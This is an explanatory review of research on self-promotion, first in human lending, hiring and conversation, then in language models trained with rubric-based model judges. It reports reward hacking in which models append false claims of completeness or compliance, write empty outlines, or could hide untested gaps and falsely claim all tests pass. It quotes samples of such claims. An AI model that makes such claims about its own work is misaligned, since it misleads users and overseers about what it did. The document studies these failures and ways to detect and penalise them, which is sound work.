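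Peng and colleagues looked for a causal effect by replacing promotional words in proposals with neutral synonyms, such as "revolutionary" with "different". A language model trained to classify sentiment usually scored the edited proposals as less positive. No grant reviewer read both versions, so the test doesn't show whether promotional words help win grants. In a separate regression, how positive a proposal sounded no longer predicted funding once the share of promotional words was included. This is some evidence that the words don't work by making the whole proposal sound positive.

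Unmeasured quality is the main alternative explanation. Applicants with better ideas may feel more justified in using strong words, and those who have learned to write good applications may have learned to use such words too. Healio's *Women less likely to use promotional language in research grant applications* (2024) describes a related study of medical grants in which men and younger lead researchers used more promotional language. If reviewers reward the words themselves, they may be favoring some groups for how they write.

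### Interviews, and what happens after the hiring

In job interviews, self-promotion is modestly associated with higher ratings. In 2014, Levashina and colleagues reported a correlation of .26 between the two in structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions. Tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as flattery, had a correlation of .13 with ratings. At a correlation of .26, a candidate who promotes themselves more than average would have about a 58% chance of an above-average rating, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

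*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) combined studies of interviews with studies of people already in a job, and found that self-focused tactics, which include self-promotion, worked better in interviews than at work. One likely reason is that a supervisor, who sees an employee's work for months, can check claims better than an interviewer who has perhaps an hour with a stranger. Interviews also invite people to talk about their strengths, so a boast that would sound odd in the office may sound normal in an interview.

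These correlations have the same weakness as the loan and grant data, since strong candidates have more achievements to mention. Interviewers may also be unable to correct for the tactic. Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014), in *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews*, warn that interviewers may wrongly believe they can see through an applicant.

Whether self-promotion helps in a job interview can also depend on the culture the recruiter comes from. *When self-promoting won't help you get a job offer* (Fradera, 2011) describes a Swiss study that found this by having 84 recruiters watch a video interview and say how likely they would be to hire the candidate.

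### Trying to impress people in conversation

In a 1986 laboratory experiment, Godfrey, Jones and Lord had pairs of people hold a casual conversation. They asked one person in each pair either to be as likeable as possible or to seem both competent and likeable. The people who tried to seem competent were liked less than those who only tried to be likeable, and their partners didn't see them as any more competent.

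Scopelliti, Loewenstein and Vosgerau (2015), in *Miscalibrated Predictions of Responses to Self-Promotion*, asked why people promote themselves if it works so badly. They first had people recall either a time they had bragged or a time someone had bragged to them. More than 70% of the listeners said they had felt something negative, such as annoyance, while 28% of the braggers thought their listener had. But braggers may remember their milder boasts, and listeners the worst ones they have heard.

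A third experiment avoided this problem by having both sides rate the same texts. Ninety-nine people each wrote a profile of five facts about themselves. About half were told to make readers as interested as possible in meeting them, and the rest were told just to present themselves. All the writers predicted how readers would rate them, and 456 other people then rated the profiles. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

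| | Ordinary profile | Profile written to impress |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, predicted by the writer | 4.85 | 5.28 |
| Liking, actual | 4.52 | 4.31 |
| Interest in meeting, predicted | 4.45 | 5.00 |
| Interest in meeting, actual | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Success, predicted | 4.04 | 4.98 |
| Success, actual | 4.39 | 4.44 |
| Bragging, writers' predictions and readers' ratings combined | 2.65 | 3.52 |

The writers who tried to impress expected readers to like them more and to find them more interesting and successful. Readers instead liked them slightly less, by a fifth of a point, and found them no more interesting or successful. The confidence interval for the difference in perceived success runs from about −0.2 to +0.3 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. The writers could choose any facts they wanted, so the two groups' profiles differed in content as well as in the amount of boasting.

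Self-promotion may also weaken the effect of real ability on trust. *Impression management attenuates the effect of ability on trust in economic exchange* (2022) varied both a person's ability and their self-promotion in a series of experiments, and found that ability increased trust less when the person also promoted themselves.

The laboratory and field results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Lenders and grant reviewers judge whether someone will repay or do good research, and they can fund someone they dislike, so liking matters less to them than it would to someone choosing a friend. This difference doesn't explain why self-promotion failed to raise perceived competence or success in the laboratory. Perhaps the applicants in the field who praised themselves were better in ways the researchers couldn't measure, in which case self-praise may have helped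 them less than the correlations suggest.

### Claiming to be better than others

How people react to a boast depends considerably on its wording. *The Hubris Hypothesis* (Hoorens, Pandelaere and colleagues, 2012) reports seven experiments in which people read a claim and judged both the claim and the person who made it. They judged "I am better than others" less favourably than "I am good", "I am as good as others" or "I am better than I used to be".

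People thought that someone who said "I am a good friend" had just as high an opinion of themselves as someone who said "I am a better friend than others". They disliked the comparison because it implied a low opinion of other people, including the reader.

*Why Self-Enhancement Provokes Dislike* (Van Damme, Hoorens and Sedikides, 2015) tested whether people object to any public comparison with others. In the first experiment, 72 students read a claim about friendship that was either favorable or unfavorable to the speaker. They thought less of speakers who claimed to be better friends than others than they did of speakers who claimed to be good friends. But they judged speakers who said they were worse friends than others about the same as speakers who said they were not good friends. In a second experiment, claiming superiority made the speaker seem less warm but no less competent.

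This suggests that people who praise themselves can avoid most of the extra penalty by not comparing themselves with others. It doesn't show that saying "I am good" helps, because the experiments compared it with other claims rather than with saying nothing. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a speaker who really is a better friend than others could presumably cause the same offence by saying so.

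### When an error comes to light

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied how people judge witnesses who turn out to be wrong. They varied the witnesses' confidence in their testimony, so the experiments concern assertiveness and stated certainty rather than self-praise.

In an experiment summarised by the British Psychological Society, people read testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. After that, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something and still be wrong.

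People were therefore judging *calibration*, meaning how well a speaker's confidence matches their chance of being right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people trust confidence because they assume it goes with accuracy when they have no other information. Once they have evidence about a particular speaker, they use that instead. This seems to take some skill, since adults in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* discredited poorly calibrated speakers, but children aged five and six did not.

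A confident speaker gains credibility immediately but loses more later if an error is discovered, so a speaker who expects to be wrong has a reason to hedge. If errors are never discovered, the confident speaker keeps the benefit and the hesitant one gets no credit for caution. Self-praise such as "I am always careful" might backfire in the same way after a careless mistake, although these experiments did not test that.

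### Who does the praising

The same praise can cause less offence when it comes from someone else. In *Overcoming the Self-Promotion Dilemma*, Pfeffer, Fong and colleagues (2006) start from earlier findings that a third party can protect people from seeming boastful, then consider intermediaries, such as agents, who have a financial interest in the person they praise. According to Rigoglioso (2006), writing for Stanford's business school, Pfeffer advises people who want to assert their competence to get an agent or a recruiter.

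An agent's praise should be worth little more as evidence than the client's own, because the agent also profits if the audience believes it. The advantage of using an agent seems to be mainly social, since the client doesn't have to boast. An independent reference should be stronger evidence, because a former employer who recommends a bad candidate risks some reputation and gains little.

Speakers can also soften self-praise by sharing the credit. *Dual-promotion* (2023) describes a trade-off in which tactics that make someone seem more competent usually make them seem less warm, and it recommends combining self-promotion with praise for colleagues. The speaker's rank matters too. In nine experiments with 2,599 people, *The Self-Promotion Boost* found that people felt more energised and positive after hearing a superior describe their achievements than after hearing a peer or subordinate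 do so. Better mood and motivation don't show that listeners believed the boast more.

### One AI answer, seen once

A rater who sees a single AI answer is in much the same position as a lender reading a stranger's loan request. The rater often can't check a claim of care or expertise, and usually won't learn later that the answer was wrong, so the conditions that discourage false self-praise between people are mostly missing. Compliance claims are the main exception, because the rater can check them on the spot. The social penalty may also be weaker, since "This is an excellent plan" doesn't put the reader down and a model judge has no obvious reason to take offence, though a human rater may still find the sentence annoying.

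## Does training teach models to praise their own answers?

Training can teach a model to praise its own answers when the judge that scores them rewards self-praise. One research team deliberately built such a judge, and the model they trained with it learned to praise its answers while getting worse at its task. In another project, nobody intended to reward self-praise, yet a keyword search eventually flagged three quarters of one model's responses for describing themselves as correct, complete or well organised.

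### How the habit spreads

Reinforcement learning responds only to the judge's total score, so it teaches the model to raise that score in whichever way is easier, by improving the answer or by exploiting the judge's bias. A small model can add "This derivation is complete" more easily than it can derive a formula.

Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt, and the judge gives a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise.

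| Response | True quality | Bonus | Judge's score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.075 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.075 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.075 |
| D, which praises itself | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.225 |

The average score is 0.675, so training makes D more likely and the other three less likely, even though D is the worst answer. Without the bonus, D would have scored 0.4 against an average of 0.55, so training would have made it less likely.

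The bonus doesn't have to be this large. D is 0.2 worse than the others, so any bonus above 0.2 puts it ahead, and if D were equally good, any bonus would put it ahead. GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, normally also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, so D would get the same push from a bonus of 0.21 as from one of 0.5. In real groups the other responses also differ in quality, so a larger bonus puts a response ahead more often, but a small one can still matter.

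A judge that overrates every response equally does not cause this problem, because adding 0.1 to all four scores also adds 0.1 to the average.

Training can't reward self-praise until the model writes some. If 1% of responses contain it and the model writes a group of eight per prompt, about 8% of groups include at least one. Each reward makes self-praise more common, so it appears in more groups and is rewarded more often. It can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Once all eight responses in a group contain it, none gains an advantage from it, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

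### A judge with a planted bonus

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows exactly how much of a score comes from bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem with CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers add the bias to the judge themselves.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Two copies of a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, acted as judges. One scored each response from 0 to 1 against a rubric. The other checked only whether the response explicitly praised itself, and self-praise added a bonus of 0.5 to the training score. For comparison, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with no bonus and with bonuses for three other features: certain words, a polite or reassuring closing, and a fixed format.

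The self-praise that emerged was about the response, not the model's character. It was typically a closing note on how good the response was or how well it met the instructions or the user's needs.

The researchers defined the start of exploitation as the first step at which the training score had diverged from the rubric score and self-praise had become common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result, which was step 478 on VerInstruct (range 478 to 492) and step 460 on HealthBench (range 460 to 466).

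The table shows how the models then did on tests of the skill they had been training for. The instruction-following test was IFBench.

| | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| After training without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| After training with the self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Both models scored worse after training with the bonus than before training. None of the other planted bonuses did as much damage. The lowest scores with those bonuses were 27.3 for instruction following and 43.2 on HealthBench. A closing note about the response could break an instruction, such as a word limit, which may explain part of the drop on IFBench. It is a less obvious explanation for the drop on HealthBench.

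Results were less consistent on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model judge. Of the models trained on VerInstruct, the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5. The CHERRL researchers suggest that the judge may reward the habits these models pick up. But of the models trained on HealthBench, the self-praising one scored lower (8.5 against 10.6), so this is weak evidence that self-praise inflated the scores.

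The rubric judge seems to have been a reasonable stand-in for true quality. Two of the researchers marked a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Why self-praise appeared so late

The model took much longer to exploit the self-praise bonus than most of the others. The researchers say this is because self-praise was initially less common in good responses than in bad ones. They measured the difference with an *odds ratio*, the odds that a successful response contains a feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. They counted a response as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5.

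| Feature with a bonus | Training data | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Polite closing | HealthBench | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | Step 116 |

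When training reinforces good responses, it also reinforces whatever else they contain. Good responses seldom contained self-praise, so learning to do the task well at first worked against learning to boast. The untrained model was already able to praise itself, and did so in 95% of 300 trials when the researchers asked it to.

The low odds ratio also means that a fair judge should have given responses with self-praise lower scores. If self-praise was rare and half of all responses were successful, seeing it should have lowered the judge's estimate of success from 50% to about 35%. This evidence comes from only one small model early in its training.

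The explanation for the delay is plausible but not well established, since it rests on six runs. A model takes longer to find rare features whether or not good responses contain them, and self-praise may have been rare. The researchers suggest that rarity is why the model never learned to exploit two of the other bonuses, one for a polite closing on VerInstruct and one for a fixed format on HealthBench.

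A planted bonus also can't measure how much credit ordinary judges give to self-praise. A bonus of 0.5 is half of the full rubric score. In Hwang and colleagues' mathematics tests, claims of care and clarity typically had an effect that would be less than 0.02 on the same scale. Reducing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed exploitation by 42 steps when it rewarded certain words on HealthBench and by 15 steps when it rewarded the fixed format on VerInstruct. But the researchers didn't repeat this test for self-praise or try a bonus close to 0.02.

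### Finding the change in training logs

A developer who doesn't know about a judge's bias sees only that scores are rising. The CHERRL researchers therefore built an AI agent to look for reward hacking in training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not how much of each score came from the bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, and counts how often the suspicious feature appears at steps in between to narrow down when it began rising sharply.

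The best version, which ran on Qwen3.5-plus, dated the start of self-praise to steps 482 and 454, close to the reference steps of 478 and 460. A simpler monitor using the same model read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the trained model's reasoning. On VerInstruct, it put the start at step 332, far too early, and on HealthBench it raised no alarm. This makes sense because a single response with a last line praising the answer isn't very suspicious. The pattern becomes clear only when such lines go from rare to routine while scores rise.

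A specialised agent may not be necessary for self-praise. Claude Code, a general coding agent, came within 15 steps of the reference in five of six attempts with different Claude models, but was about 300 steps too early in the sixth. The specialised agent was more accurate across all the biases and cost about 5 cents per run, compared with 46 cents to $1.56 for Claude Code.

Another version of the specialised agent was only one step off in dating the start of self-praise on HealthBench, but it misdiagnosed the problem as a format template. The researchers tested the detectors only on the six runs where the model had exploited the bonus. They left out the two where it hadn't, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm during healthy training.

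### Self-praise that nobody planted

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to imitate answers written by a larger "teacher" model, then trained them through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The judge used an ordinary rubric with no bonus for self-praise.

On science questions, self-descriptions became more common during the second stage. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses (75.2%) for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure, length or use of numbers. These were mostly compliance and competence claims.

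Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The average score for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since the other responses kept their original scores, the flagged ones must have lost an average of about 0.57, slightly more than the bonus planted in CHERRL. Some of this loss may have occurred because the new instructions made the judge stricter in general.

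One physics question shows what the original judge was accepting. The task was to give the probability of each possible arrangement of particles (a Boltzmann distribution) when the particles must stay a minimum distance apart. It also required deriving the partition function, Z, which makes those probabilities add up to 1. The table compares this model's answer with one from a model that had a different first stage of training.

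| First stage | What the answer offered | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | Statements that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived" and that the answer "covers the full required derivation" | 1.000 |
| Alternative method | A formula for Z that counts only the allowed arrangements, and the probability of each arrangement as e^(−βE)/Z | 0.648 |

The first answer also claimed to be at least 7,000 words long. That was almost certainly false, because under the study's default settings the judge could read only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), too few for the question, the rubric and an answer of that length.

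The maximum rubric score had become so common that it was no longer much use for training. In 41.2% of groups, all eight responses to the same prompt received it, so the rubric did not reward a real derivation more than a claim to have written one. Only other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for excessive length, could still separate the responses in those groups.

The training also taught the models some science. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade answers to separate test questions and told it to ignore unsupported claims. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.606 to 0.682 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 0.682 to 0.815. These scores are much higher than 0.404, perhaps because the grader and questions were different or because the tested versions had gone through less training. The 0.404 score describes one set of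 responses at one point in training, and the same training method can give better results.

### Where the habit may have come from

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model first learned the habit from its teacher. The teacher had the rubric and was instructed to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring, so its answers may have contained claims of compliance alongside real content. A student that imitated these answers would learn to write both, and reinforcement learning would then favor the claims because they earned points more easily than real content did.

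The models may have learned to praise themselves from the teacher's answers, but the study doesn't establish this. Wang and colleagues don't report how often those answers contained self-praise. They also trained models by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. If the share of self-praising responses also rose in those models, the teacher's answers couldn't be the whole explanation. In CHERRL, Qwen3-4B learned to praise itself without first imitating a teacher, although the planted bonus was large.

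A further experiment partly supports the idea. Wang and colleagues changed the teacher's instructions to ask for a complete answer, with no mention of maximising a score. After imitation and reinforcement learning, this teacher's student developed a different trick, writing outlines that told the reader what to include, such as "Provide a quantitative example", without providing one. An outline about why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation got 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

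The teacher's instructions may influence which shortcut a model learns, but changing them didn't remove the judge's underlying weakness. The outlines contain no praise, but like the false compliance claims, they mention the content the rubric requires, and the judge apparently gave credit for the mention. This suggests that the judge may have been checking for the right topics rather than for finished work, and may have rewarded self-praise only because it was one way to mention those topics.

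### A first stage that largely avoided it

In the alternative first stage, called *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answer and the teacher comments on it one token at a time:

1. The student writes part of an answer, such as "The pH of pure water".
2. The teacher, which can see the rubric, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. It might favor "changes", if the rubric asks about the effect of temperature.
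3. The student adjusts its own probabilities to be closer to the teacher's.

The student never trains on a complete answer from the teacher, so it may be less likely to copy a closing line about meeting the criteria. After the student went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889.

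The original score of 0.894 is higher than the 0.830 that the same judge gave the self-praising model before regrading. Self-praise was therefore not the best available strategy, even with a judge that was easy to fool. Reinforcement learning builds on what a model already tends to write, so it can settle on a shortcut even when proper answers would have scored higher.

The small drop after regrading is weaker evidence than it looks, because only flagged responses could be regraded and more than 98% of this model's responses automatically kept their original scores. The few regraded responses lost roughly 0.3 each. If the model had learned to praise itself in words the search didn't cover, both the 1.7% and the 0.889 would be too favorable.

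The GPT-4o-mini scores are a fairer comparison because that grader checked every answer for unsupported claims. They also favor the alternative method on science questions, by 0.735 to 0.682 for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.829 to 0.815 for the larger one. The method therefore seems to help, but by much less than the difference between 0.889 and 0.404.

The alternative may also work for a reason unrelated to copying. A model that already writes better answers has less to gain from a shortcut. This probably isn't the main reason, since the two methods produced similar science scores before reinforcement learning (0.642 against 0.606 for the smaller model).

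The findings come from small models and a single training judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge better at spotting unsupported claims could change which habits training reinforces. The keyword search is also crude and could flag an accurate description of an answer's structure as easily as an empty boast.

### Other cases of the same habit

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, so the problem is not confined to very small models. After examining early responses with suspiciously high scores, they wrote a filter to penalise praise for the user's question and praise for the response itself, such as "This is a high-quality response". They don't report how common this self-praise was.

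In *Generative RLHF-V*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) deliberately overtrained a model that answers questions about images, along with the reward model that scored it, using five passes through the data instead of the usual two. The model began praising its own answers, adding long passages about their advantages.

GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, also gave answers with those passages very high scores in side-by-side comparisons, and it often repeated the model's praise in its explanations. When the researchers cut the praise out by hand, the answers scored below those of a model with normal training. This is good evidence that a habit learned from one judge can mislead another, and that the praise had hidden worse answers. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that overtraining had made the reward model worse at reading text in images, so it relied more on what the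 answer claimed.

The training method may also have helped self-praise spread. The reward model compared the responses to each prompt in pairs and averaged the scores. Direct comparisons can turn a slight preference for praise into a consistent advantage, as they seem to do when agents choose between tools.

None of these projects reports that a model learned to call itself honest or caring. The models learned to make claims about their answers, which the judges were grading. If a judge rewarded claims of virtue, models could presumably learn to make those too.

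### When a weak judge leads to something else

A model can exploit a judge without obviously praising itself. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, three leading models checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly received credit. The table shows the share of that new credit that all three rejected.

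| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by the reason for the judge's mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response had left out or merely implied, and in 29.4% it accepted content that was related but not specific enough.

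Self-praise isn't one of these categories, but it may still have played a part, because the researchers classified the judges' mistakes and not the wording that caused them. If a response said "the full derivation is covered" and the judge gave credit for a derivation that wasn't there, the case would fall into the second group. We therefore can't tell from the study how many of the mistakes involved self-praise. The study does show that judges make many similar mistakes for other reasons. If boasts caused only a few of the mistakes, removing every boast would leave most of the problem.

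The study also gives some reason to expect larger models to exploit weak judges too. When the researchers repeated the medical training with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of undeserved new credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Judge quality mattered much more than model size. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the stronger judge it was still improving when training ended.

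## How can training discourage self-praise without discouraging honest reports?

Several developers have penalised self-praise during training and report that this worked, though they give few numbers. Protecting honest reports is harder, and Moonshot AI warns that its own rules also discourage models from admitting doubt. OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for reporting accurately on its own answer and keeping that reward separate from the answer's score.

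### What each sentence should earn

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug and run 12 tests, of which 11 passed. The user also needs the fix to work on Windows, where the agent hasn't tried it. The agent's closing message could include any of these sentences.

| Sentence | Kind | What it should earn |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an excellent, complete fix." | Empty self-praise | Nothing, or a small deduction |
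| "I ran 12 tests and 11 passed." | True, checkable report | No deduction for reporting the failure, and perhaps a small bonus |
| "I haven't tried this on Windows." | Honest caveat | At least as much as leaving the gap unmentioned |
| "All 12 tests pass." | False completion claim | A deduction large enough that lying doesn't pay |

Training can easily penalise the caveat by accident. Ignoring the failed test, suppose that complete work scores 1.0 and that skipping Windows should lower the score by 0.2. If the agent doesn't mention that it skipped Windows, the judge notices 60% of the time, so the agent's average score is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. If the agent does mention it, its score is always 0.8. Training would therefore teach the agent not to mention such gaps.

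A bonus of more than 0.08 for the caveat would fix this, but it has to stay below 0.2, or the agent would do better by skipping the test and admitting it than by running the test. The judge also has to confirm that the gap described in the caveat is real, or the agent could collect the bonus by adding invented caveats to finished work.

How often the judge checks matters most for discouraging the false claim. Suppose the failed test should also lower the score by 0.2, and the judge accepts "All 12 tests pass" unless it reads the log. If it reads the log half the time, an extra deduction of just over 0.2 for lying makes the false claim score lower on average than an honest report. If it reads the log only 10% of the time, the extra deduction has to exceed 1.8, which is more than the whole score.

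### Rules against self-praise

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Llama 4 Maverick model to follow complicated instructions. A model judge checked each response against a rubric and gave it 1 point if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Early in the project, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its responses. These claims misled the judge into approving responses that should have failed.

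The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. The model had to give "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the response had to be complete, with its last sentence intact. A response that failed either criterion lost the full point.

He and colleagues report that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with an example rather than a count. A user asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the extra criteria, the model followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then claimed that about half the jokes involved fruit or vegetables, when four of the five did. With the extra criteria, the model wrote five jokes and no commentary, which removed the false claim, but it still didn't follow the user's instruction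 because all five jokes involved fruit or vegetables.

The trained model met every criterion on 58.1% of the *AdvancedIF* benchmark, up from 51.4%. That gain came from the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the rule against self-evaluation contributed.

Huang and colleagues used a more precise filter. It flags statements that call the response good, notes that praise its completeness, structure or sources, and similar praise in bold type. It does not flag praise for the subject matter, such as "Physics is an objective science." Any flagged response scores zero, whatever its other merits.

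Giving self-praising answers a score of zero works even if the developer doesn't know how biased the judge is. In the earlier example, the judge added 0.5 for self-praise, so the worst of four answers scored 0.9 and the others 0.6. Deducting 0.2 for self-praise would still leave the worst answer ahead, at 0.7. A score of zero puts it last, however large the judge's bonus.

The drawback is that a response flagged by mistake also gets no reward. One of the filter's examples of text to flag is a note that the response follows the latest guidelines and explains them objectively and accurately. The claim about guidelines could be true and easy to check, but an otherwise excellent medical answer would get no reward if it included that note.

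Huang and colleagues report that the filter made training more stable and let them train for longer without sudden jumps in score. They don't give figures for this, or for how often the model praised itself before and after.

### When the rules also suppress doubt

For part of its training, Kimi K2 compared its own responses to the same prompt in pairs, using a set of rubrics that included the rule against explaining why a response is good or how it fulfilled the request. According to Moonshot AI's technical report on *Kimi K2* (2025), the model could weigh most rules against its own judgement, so a response that broke this one didn't necessarily lose the comparison.

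The same report warns that the rubrics may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. It gives two reasons: the rules prohibit self-assessments, including disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics reward a single, clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation or an explanation. Moonshot suggests that future versions could treat well-founded uncertainty more carefully, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

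As printed, the rule against self-justification covers only explanations of why a response is good, not admissions such as "I might be wrong." So a developer could presumably keep the ban on self-praise and drop the ban on hedging. The preference for a single, clear answer would remain, and it might discourage caveats on its own.

The table shows how each project's rules, read literally, would treat the four sentences.

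| Sentence | He and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | *Kimi K2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an excellent, complete fix." | May be too short to count as "very verbose" | Probably scores zero | Penalised |
| "I ran 12 tests and 11 passed." | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| "I haven't tried this on Windows." | Probably allowed | Allowed | May count as a disclaimer |
| "All 12 tests pass." (false) | Allowed unless the judge finds the failure | Allowed | Possibly caught by a separate check |

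The separate check, used in Kimi K2's training on complex instructions, looked for responses in which the model falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. This directly targets the most harmful kind of sentence, but Moonshot doesn't report how many false claims the check caught.

Meta's all-or-nothing scoring also discourages caveats. A response that misses one of six instructions earns the full point if the judge doesn't notice, but nothing if the model admits the failure. The incentive to hide a small failure is therefore as large as possible. He and colleagues had a reason to score this way, since partial credit produced a weaker model (53.6% on their benchmark, compared with 58.1% with all-or-nothing scoring).

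None of the three projects reports whether true reports or caveats became rarer. A developer could measure this fairly simply by collecting tasks that the model can't fully complete and counting how often it admits that before and after training.

### Judges that are harder to fool

Training does not encourage self-praise if the judge gives no credit for it. The tests of model judges showed that warning or retraining the judge can help. Choosing a better judge can also help.

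When He and colleagues trained their judge on experts' verdicts, its agreement with human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. These are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when a judge wrongly approves or wrongly rejects items.

One example is a request for a dragon-themed party invitation containing only five exclamation marks. The model trained with the original judge wrote an invitation with far too many, stated that the total was five, and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly. As with the jokes, training with the better judge removed the self-description but not the error. That model wrote one invitation and made no claims about it, but it also used more than five exclamation marks.

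Available judges vary considerably in quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares candidate judges with the majority verdict of three leading models. The table shows the share of all criteria that each candidate approved but the majority rejected.

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
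| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

These differences grew during training. A model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge received about seven times as much undeserved credit as one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The study didn't test self-praise separately, but a judge that approves fewer missing items should also be less likely to accept a false claim that they are present.

Even a strong judge can't make up for gaps in a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a medical model trained with the stronger judge against the same model before training. Leading models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained version scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower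 for conciseness.

The researchers' likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. They call the link a correlation because they didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

The same imbalance affects self-praise. A careful judge gives no credit for "The derivation is complete" when there is no derivation. But if no criterion forbids the sentence, the judge can't deduct points for it. So a better judge may keep training from increasing self-praise but fail to remove what a model already writes.

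If a rubric awards points for including a disclaimer, a model can earn them by ending every answer with the same one, which doesn't help the user know which answers to doubt. A criterion that requires a specific caveat, such as "states that the fix is untested on Windows", would be harder to satisfy with stock wording.

### Changing how the criteria add up

Most rubrics add up points, so a response can make up for a serious failure with several easy successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this in medical advice. After a Qwen3-4B model was trained with an ordinary rubric, its score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written to test whether an answer makes the right decision. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the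 doctors' criteria for the case.

The researchers then sorted the same criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. They also gave each group a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. With this rubric, the model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the ordinary ones. These results were clearly better than those from ordinary training, but the untrained model still scored much higher on the doctors' criteria.

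A failure clause could also cover false reports. For example, the coding agent might fail the whole group of testing criteria if its closing message contradicts the test log. Neat code or a clear explanation then couldn't make up for a false "All 12 tests pass." An honest "11 passed" wouldn't trigger the clause. The study didn't test such a clause, and it would work only if the judge could see the log.

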